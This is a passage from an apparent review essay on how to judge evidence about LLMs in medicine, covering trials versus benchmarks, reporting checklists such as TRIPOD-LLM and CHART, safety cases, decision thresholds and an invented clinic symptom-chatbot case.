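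Ferreira and Rosa grouped the findings of their 78 studies by theme because the designs and outcomes varied too much to pool. This gives readers no overall number, but an average of such different results would have had no clear meaning.

### Doubts that AI ethics and AI safety share

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, two research communities that often disagree. AI ethics mostly studies harms such as discrimination and being unable to appeal against automated decisions, while AI safety concentrates on technical failures, misuse and catastrophic risks. An LLM classified 95.4% of the papers with available text as not engaging seriously with the other community.

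Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the remaining 163 papers more closely. The most common theme was that claims about safety need evidence to be authoritative. It appeared in 53 of the 71 ethics papers (74.65%) and 70 of the 92 safety papers (76.09%).

The collected quotations from ethics and safety papers show similar doubts about measurement. One ethics paper criticises many benchmarks for never defining what they measure. Another argues that tests of a model's output can't measure its effect on people's beliefs and behaviour. A safety paper notes that a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity, may seem to detect whether a sentence is true when it has only detected a word such as "not". Social scientists would call all three problems of validity.

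The percentages are weaker evidence of doubt than the quotations. A paper counted towards the theme whether it recommended or criticised safety benchmarks, and across all themes the papers endorsed a risk or remedy about 71% of the time and contested one about 1%. The percentages also describe only the small minority of papers that engage with the other field. An LLM assigned the themes, and the researchers did not compare its work with an independent human reading.

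The study also gives a reason to compare fairness and safety findings before acting on either. One of the papers reports that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. The same change could therefore count as an improvement for a safety team and a failure for a fairness team. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying how safeguards from the two fields interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

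### Whether trials should come before use

Many medical reviewers want randomized trials before hospitals adopt LLMs. Chen and colleagues call for larger prospective trials first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found the evidence on clinicians who work with LLMs highly uncertain. They recommend preregistered trials at several hospitals that measure the same core outcomes and prioritize safety and errors. Medical researchers have good reasons for this caution. The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats looked beneficial until researchers counted deaths in a trial, and the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial could name the right conditions but did not help people name them.

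Critics of this position argue that models change before trials end, and peer review adds to the delay. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Not Every Input Needs Everything* that peer review alone often takes 6 to 18 months in computer science research on systems that choose which model or component handles a request. They therefore included preprints, which researchers publish before review, and assessed the quality of each study directly.

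Supporters of trials can reply that a new version of a model does not necessarily make an old result irrelevant. Under GRADE, a mismatch between the version tested and the new one lowers certainty only if there is reason to expect a different effect. Some of what a trial measures, such as whether clinicians read the alerts, may depend more on the interface and the clinicians' training than on the model.

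The strength of this reply depends on how similar the versions are. Guyatt and colleagues can usually apply a drug trial to slightly different patients because experience has shown that relative effects seldom change. Nobody has a comparable record for versions of LLMs, and in Young and Matthews' pain study, even two copies of the same model differed in how often they recommended a high dose. An operator who relies on a trial of an older version therefore needs at least a quick test of whether the new one behaves the same way.

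Medicine has faced a similar problem with a changing virus. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. After the omicron variant spread, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. The organisation's experts had no trials with omicron, but concluded that the earlier trials were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the antibodies. A hospital could likewise stop relying on a successful trial of an LLM when a fast benchmark shows that an update has removed the ability that produced the benefit.

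Critics also argue against waiting for trials before acting on severe harms, since many are too rare for a trial to detect or too dangerous to induce. Even in medicine, regulators do not wait for a randomized trial to confirm that a drug causes birth defects.

Weak evidence can lead to harmful decisions. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, indirect evidence encouraged many doctors to use hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, an enthusiasm that Guyatt and colleagues call misguided. Restricting a chatbot on weak evidence could also leave some people without useful medical advice.

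Hydroxychloroquine's supporters claimed a benefit, while McBride's letter about thalidomide warned of a harm. It is reasonable to demand a trial before a company claims that its tool makes patients healthier, but to limit a dangerous ability on weaker evidence while researchers investigate. GRADE allows for this because it rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. It is harder to agree on how long such a limit should last if better evidence never arrives, and on who should have to produce that evidence.

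### Evidence ladders designed for AI

Several recent proposals try to replace or supplement the medical hierarchy. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) arranges ways of detecting bias into two hierarchies. One concerns internal validity, which here means whether a model's behaviour results from its intended design rather than from a flaw such as unrepresentative data. The other concerns external validity, or whether the system still performs well with other people and in other settings. The methods range from simple accuracy measures to continuous monitoring after release.

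A model can work exactly as designed and still fail in a clinic, so it is useful to keep evidence about these two questions separate. But evidence from later in a system's life isn't always stronger. Monitoring after release covers real users, but without a comparison group it may not show whether the system caused what happened to them. A small randomized trial before release could answer that question better.

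Other proposals rank the sources behind a test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) puts current evidence-based guidelines in the top tier, professional consensus statements in the middle, and textbooks and hospital procedures at the bottom. It links each medical claim in its scoring rules to a passage in a source, and records the source's tier separately from the certainty of its evidence. A doctor who disagrees with a score can therefore trace the expected answer to its source. Because the tiers rate only the sources of the answer key, a model that matches excellent guidelines on written cases may still perform poorly with real patients. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that the tiers are not a validated grading system.

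*Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* sorts studies into informal tiers because their designs varied too much for a formal assessment of bias. It gives more weight to studies with real clinical data and tests at outside institutions. These preferences are sensible, but without fixed rules two reviewers could rank the same study differently.

Mai and colleagues made a more formal assessment in computer science, reviewing 2,289 studies and rating the comparisons in them on six kinds of possible bias. They judged 38% of the comparisons to be at high risk of bias, rising to 48% for systems that divide work among several AI agents. Only 25% of the papers with experiments reported how much results varied between runs with different random seeds. This approach examines the flaws in each comparison instead of assigning a level to its design. Evaluators could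 adapt it to safety tests by adding questions about contamination, the accuracy of the judge model and whether the system detected that it was being tested.

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes that researchers who use AI state both the claim their evidence supports and a stronger claim it does not support. Evaluators could easily do the same. For the hiring audit, they would state that changing names moved the ratings of 12 invented applications by less than a set margin, but that this does not show that the models treat Black job applicants fairly. This approach works for both reproduced failures and trials, which no single ladder does. However, people must still agree on what the evidence supports, and a company could choose an absurdly strong unsupported claim to make its real one look modest.

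The best test of any ladder of evidence would be whether its higher levels predict real events better than its lower ones. Researchers could collect systems already tested in several ways, follow them in use, and see which results predicted later errors. Alaa and colleagues did this on a small scale for exam questions. A similar comparison of audits, simulated patients and small trials would show whether these methods are ranked correctly.

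## Reporting the results and reaching a decision

Readers need to know what the researchers did to judge how certain a finding is, and many reports on LLMs leave out basic facts. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checked 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. All named the model, but only 27.6% gave its exact version, 41.1% gave the full prompts and 22.8% reported how many times the researchers put each question to the model. Anyone repeating most of these tests would have to guess some of these details.

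### What readers from another field need

Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, point out that "GPT-4o" could refer to any of several dated versions, and that a chatbot's website may switch between them without notice. A clinician may not expect this, because a drug's name refers to a fixed formula. A report should therefore give the exact version and, for a commercial product, the dates of the queries.

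It should also give the full prompts, because changing one word can change the answers. Park and colleagues cite a study in which a model gave substantially different answers when asked to "determine" a standard risk category for liver scans rather than "calculate" it.

Researchers need to report their settings, including the temperature, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of independent runs. Its score is 60% if researchers average the runs, 65% if they take a majority vote of three, and 94% if they count any correct answer in three tries. They also need to state whether they started a new session for each question.

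Social scientists will want to know who rated the answers, what instructions the raters had and how often they agreed. Readers who run clinical trials will look for the main outcome and the date when the researchers fixed it. The report should give counts and intervals for each subgroup, because a statement that "results were similar across groups" could be based on 15 people.

The report should also state what the study could not have detected, such as a racial gap below 8 percentage points, and which conclusions its design can't support. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, for example, warns readers not to treat its results as a permanent ranking of models or as evidence about patients' outcomes.

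### Which checklist fits which study

Medical journals increasingly require authors to complete a reporting checklist. Each checklist covers a particular kind of study, and expert panels usually write it by voting on which items to include.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of studies, and researchers complete only the items that fit their design and task. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025), known as CHART, covers tests of chatbots that give health advice, so it is the closest fit for a symptom chatbot. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) covers the first small-scale use with real patients. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports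 for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) covers randomized trials.

| Checklist | Kind of study | Length | Details it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Developing or testing an LLM for healthcare | 19 items, 50 subitems | Dates of the oldest and newest text used; raters' qualifications and agreement |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Measuring an LLM's accuracy | 8 categories | Repeat runs and how researchers combined them; overlap between test and training data |
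| CHART | Testing a chatbot's health advice | 12 items, 39 subitems | How researchers developed the prompts; when and where they ran them |
| DECIDE-AI | Early live use in a clinic | 27 items | Malfunctions, users' learning curves, changes to the system during the study |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomized trial | 14 items added to a general list of 25 | How the output affected decisions; an analysis of the system's errors, or a reason for having none |

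An evaluator who follows one product from benchmark to trial will need several of these lists. CHART, for example, does not apply to randomized trials or to studies that follow patients over time. The lists also change. CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 general checklist for trials, which the *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since updated to 30 items. Mese and Kocak (2026) published REFINE, another checklist for medical studies of LLMs and similar models.

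None of the five lists in the table is designed for a counterfactual audit. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of bias, but it has no item on how the researchers signalled a person's group. An auditor who completed every item could still leave out the names or dialect used, the noise floor and the equivalence margin. The lists also don't require red teams to report the number of independent campaigns, the tries allowed per request, the testers' skills or whether the same team could break a system already known to be unsafe. Until a suitable list exists, evaluators can add these details themselves.

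There is also a gap in reporting guidance for interviews and focus groups about a chatbot's harms. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* describes a checklist under development for qualitative research, but it is meant for studies that use LLMs as a research tool.

It isn't clear how much the checklists have improved reporting so far. Suh and colleagues compared radiology studies from before and after TRIPOD-LLM was first published in July 2024. The only significant change was a fall in the share of studies that reported full prompts, from 51.6% to 30.3%. The data end five months after publication, so many of the later studies were probably complete before the checklist was available.

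Vasey and colleagues warn that following DECIDE-AI does not show that a study's methods are sound. Their panel considered users' trust in the system important but left it out of the guideline because there was no accepted way to measure it. Requiring 80% of a panel's votes for each item tends to exclude topics on which experts still disagree.

### Building a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, drew on 112 papers to adapt the method to AI. They divide a safety case into three parts:

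- A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "adults who use version 3 of this chatbot miss no more emergencies than they would without it".
- *Evidence* is a test result, record or other established fact.
- An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example: "The people in the trial resemble our patients, so our patients should do about as well."

Writing the argument down separately makes it easier to challenge. Engineers use the term *defeater* for a doubt that would defeat part of a safety case. A doubt can concern the evidence, for example if the developer trained the model on the test cases. It can concern the argument, for example if the trial's participants were much younger than the clinic's patients. It can also come from evidence that directly contradicts the claim, such as a series of missed heart attacks. The evaluator has to answer each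 doubt, narrow the claim or report the doubt as unresolved.

A fair objection to safety cases is that their writers usually want approval, and that a long document may persuade readers without being true. One defence is to pay someone outside the project to look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check whether each case is complete and its evidence authentic.

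In a safety case, a benchmark supports claims about what the system does when given complete information, and an audit supports claims about group differences for the cues tested. Only a trial directly supports the claim that people do better with the system than without it. Monitoring shows whether these results still hold and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for.

Evidence about AI systems also goes out of date faster than evidence about aircraft software. Lee and colleagues note that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, whereas a company that builds on someone else's LLM may not control when the model changes. The claim should therefore name the model version, and the case should list the changes that would require new tests.

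### Why weak evidence does not always add up

Three tests that give the same result are convincing only if each could have been wrong for a different reason. Suppose a chatbot passes a benchmark, an audit and a test with simulated patients, all using the same written cases. If those cases state every symptom clearly, none of the tests can show whether the chatbot fails when people describe their symptoms badly.

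Suppose also that an acceptable chatbot would always pass. An unacceptable one would pass each test 20% of the time if the cases are realistic. But there is a 30% chance that the cases are too easy, and then it would pass every time. The probability that an unacceptable chatbot passes one test is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

and the probability that it passes all three is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.31

An evaluator who initially saw a 50% chance that the chatbot was unacceptable should lower that to 31% after it passes one test and 23% after it passes three. Someone who treated the tests as independent would multiply the odds by 0.44 three times and wrongly get 8%. More tests with the same cases could not lower the figure below 23%. If the chatbot also passed a trial with real users that an unacceptable chatbot would pass 20% of the time, the figure would fall to about 6%, because the trial doesn't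 share the flaw in the test cases.

### How much evidence is enough

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, express the decision as a rule:

take action D only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

Conf(D | E) is the confidence that the evidence E justifies the decision D, and τ is a threshold that depends on the stakes and on which mistake would be worse. Decision-makers have to set τ in advance, or they could lower it to fit the results.

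Srivastava and Sah give the example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both measure 94% accuracy. One introduced it in a randomized rollout, records when doctors overrule it and checks whether its performance drifts. The other has only the accuracy figure. They conclude that only the first hospital can defend its decision with high confidence. This is correct but incomplete, because the first hospital's better records might also show that the model doesn't help. The paper contains no data or recommended thresholds, so organisations have to derive their own thresholds.

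The costs of the two possible mistakes give one way to do this. Let p be the probability that a system is unacceptably harmful, M the cost of releasing it if it is, and F the cost of withholding it if it isn't. Releasing it has the lower expected cost if p × M is less than (1 − p) × F, which means

p < F/(F + M)

If a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability of harm, p, has to be below 1/21, or about 5%, to justify taking no action. If it is only twice as bad, p can be as high as 33%. This is why the same evidence can justify one decision but not another. An employer can shuffle a list of applicants with almost no effort, so weak evidence that a model favours the first name is enough reason to do it. Withdrawing a chatbot that many people rely on needs stronger evidence, unless the suspected harm is severe.

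The same reasoning applies to each patient. McKinney and colleagues recommend *decision curve analysis* for tools whose output leads directly to action. It uses the lowest probability of an emergency, t, at which a patient would choose to go to hospital:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have an emergency, and a chatbot sends 45 of them to hospital along with 150 others. If patients would go to hospital at a 2% risk of an emergency, the chatbot's net benefit is about 42 per 1,000, compared with 31 for sending everyone. If they would go at a 0.5% risk, the net benefit is 44 for the chatbot and 45 for sending everyone. The chatbot is therefore useful for the first group, but slightly worse than sending everyone for the more cautious group.

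Being able to reverse a decision limits the harm from a mistake, but only if someone would notice the mistake. A clinic can switch off a chatbot in minutes, though that doesn't help a patient whose heart attack the chatbot has already missed. A developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

The people who set the threshold often don't bear the risk. A clinic saves nurses' time when a chatbot answers questions, but patients suffer when it misses an emergency. Managers who set M and F by themselves may accept too much risk, which is a good reason to give patients a vote. If the risk falls mainly on one group, such as people who speak little English, that group needs its own limit.

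### An invented case: a symptom chatbot for a clinic network

In this invented case, a network of 12 clinics is considering a chatbot for its website. The chatbot would advise adults whether to care for themselves, book an appointment or seek emergency care. Patients now read the website's health pages or phone a clinic. The vendor has promised not to change the model for a year without notice.

A panel of 20 patients, nurses and managers first defines the main harm as a patient with an emergency choosing less urgent care. The panel considers a chatbot unacceptable if it raises the share of people who do this by more than 3 percentage points. It judges that releasing an unacceptable chatbot would be 20 times as bad as withholding an acceptable one, so the network will release a chatbot only if the probability that it is unacceptable is below 5%.

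The plan fits on one page:

| Stage | Who leads it | Limit set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define harm | Social scientist | 75% of the panel agrees | 16 of 20 agree (80%) |
| Benchmark | Computer scientist, with emergency physicians | Upper bound on missed emergencies below 5% | Missed 6 of 300 (2%; interval 0.7% to 4.3%) |
| Audit by race | Social scientist | 90% interval within 3 points either way | Gap of 0.6 points (−1.0 to 2.2) in 1,000 pairs |
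| Audit by language | Social scientist, with bilingual clinicians | Same | Gap of 2.0 points (−2.0 to 6.0) in 200 pairs |
| Safety test | Security specialist | Upper bound on dangerous replies below 0.3% | None in 1,500 independent prompts (bound 0.2%) |
| User trial | Clinical trialist, with a specialist in how people use software | Users at most 3 points worse, including the interval | 6 points worse (0.6 to 11.4) |
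| Safety case | Safety engineer from outside the project | No open doubt about the main claim | 2 of 11 doubts still open |
| Live monitoring | Nurse manager and patient-safety officer | Fewer than 8 missed in the first 150 emergencies | Not yet started |

A statistician checks the sample size and the analysis at every stage. In the language audit, for example, 200 pairs were too few to decide whether Spanish speakers get worse advice, because the interval for the gap includes both zero and twice the limit.

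The benchmark and the user trial appear to conflict. On the benchmark, the chatbot alone missed only 2% of the 300 emergencies. In the trial, each of 1,200 adults imagined having one of these emergencies, and the network randomly assigned half to the chatbot and half to the health pages and phone line. With the chatbot, 228 of 600 people (38%) chose care that was not urgent enough, compared with 192 of 600 (32%) without it.

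Both results can be true because the benchmark gave the chatbot every symptom and the participants did not. In 150 of the 228 failures, the participant never mentioned the decisive symptom. In another 60, the chatbot recommended emergency care but the participant chose something else. In the remaining 18, the chatbot had the facts but gave bad advice. A more accurate model would therefore prevent few of the failures, but asking participants better questions might prevent many.

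The network should give the trial more weight in this decision rather than average the two results, because patients will use the chatbot as the trial's participants did. Assuming no prior view, the trial's results imply a probability of about 86% that the chatbot is unacceptable, far above the limit of 5%. The vendor objects that real patients might describe their symptoms more fully than the participants did, but it has no evidence for this, and the benchmark can't provide any.

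Rejecting the chatbot outright would also leave patients at risk, because people without it chose badly in 32% of emergencies. The network therefore decides to release it at two clinics for three months, in English only. The chatbot asks a fixed set of questions and passes the answers to a nurse, who phones every patient within 30 minutes. The nurse decides what to advise before seeing the chatbot's recommendation, which patients never see. If a patient reports chest pain or trouble breathing, an ordinary software rule immediately displays the emergency number.

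This version is less risky because a nurse makes each decision and the network can end the release within a day. The panel now considers a mistaken release only twice as bad as a mistaken refusal, which raises the limit on the probability of unacceptable harm from 5% to 33%. The clinicians on the panel estimate that probability at about 10%, based on judgment rather than measurement. Even if the true probability were three times as high, it would still be under the limit.

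The network expects 3,000 conversations, or about 33 calls a day, which will take five and a half hours of a nurse's time each day at ten minutes per call. It expects about 150 of the conversations to concern emergencies. The network will reject the current version of the chatbot if its hidden recommendations would have missed 8 or more of the 150 emergencies. A chatbot that misses 2% of emergencies has about a 1% chance of failing this test, and one that misses 10% has about a 99% chance.

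The network also writes down what would make it change its decision earlier. It will stop the release if reviewers attribute a serious injury to the chatbot or to waiting for the nurse, if more than 5% of patients wait longer than 30 minutes, or if the vendor changes the model without notice. The patient-safety officer can stop the release without asking the managers who bought the product.

To let patients use the chatbot without a nurse, the network would need a new user trial of the version with fixed questions. If that version only matched the health pages and phone line, showing that it was no more than 3 points worse would take about 3,800 people per group. If it lowered the share of bad choices by 8 points, 600 per group would probably be enough. Adding Spanish would require an audit, which would need about 1,150 pairs if there is in fact no gap, and then a trial with Spanish speakers.

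The last reason to end the release is that the chatbot doesn't help. Srivastava and Sah separate deciding whether a system may operate from deciding whether it deserves more money. If the nurses' calls take as long with the chatbot's notes as without them and patients do no better, the network should stop paying for it, even if it has harmed nobody.
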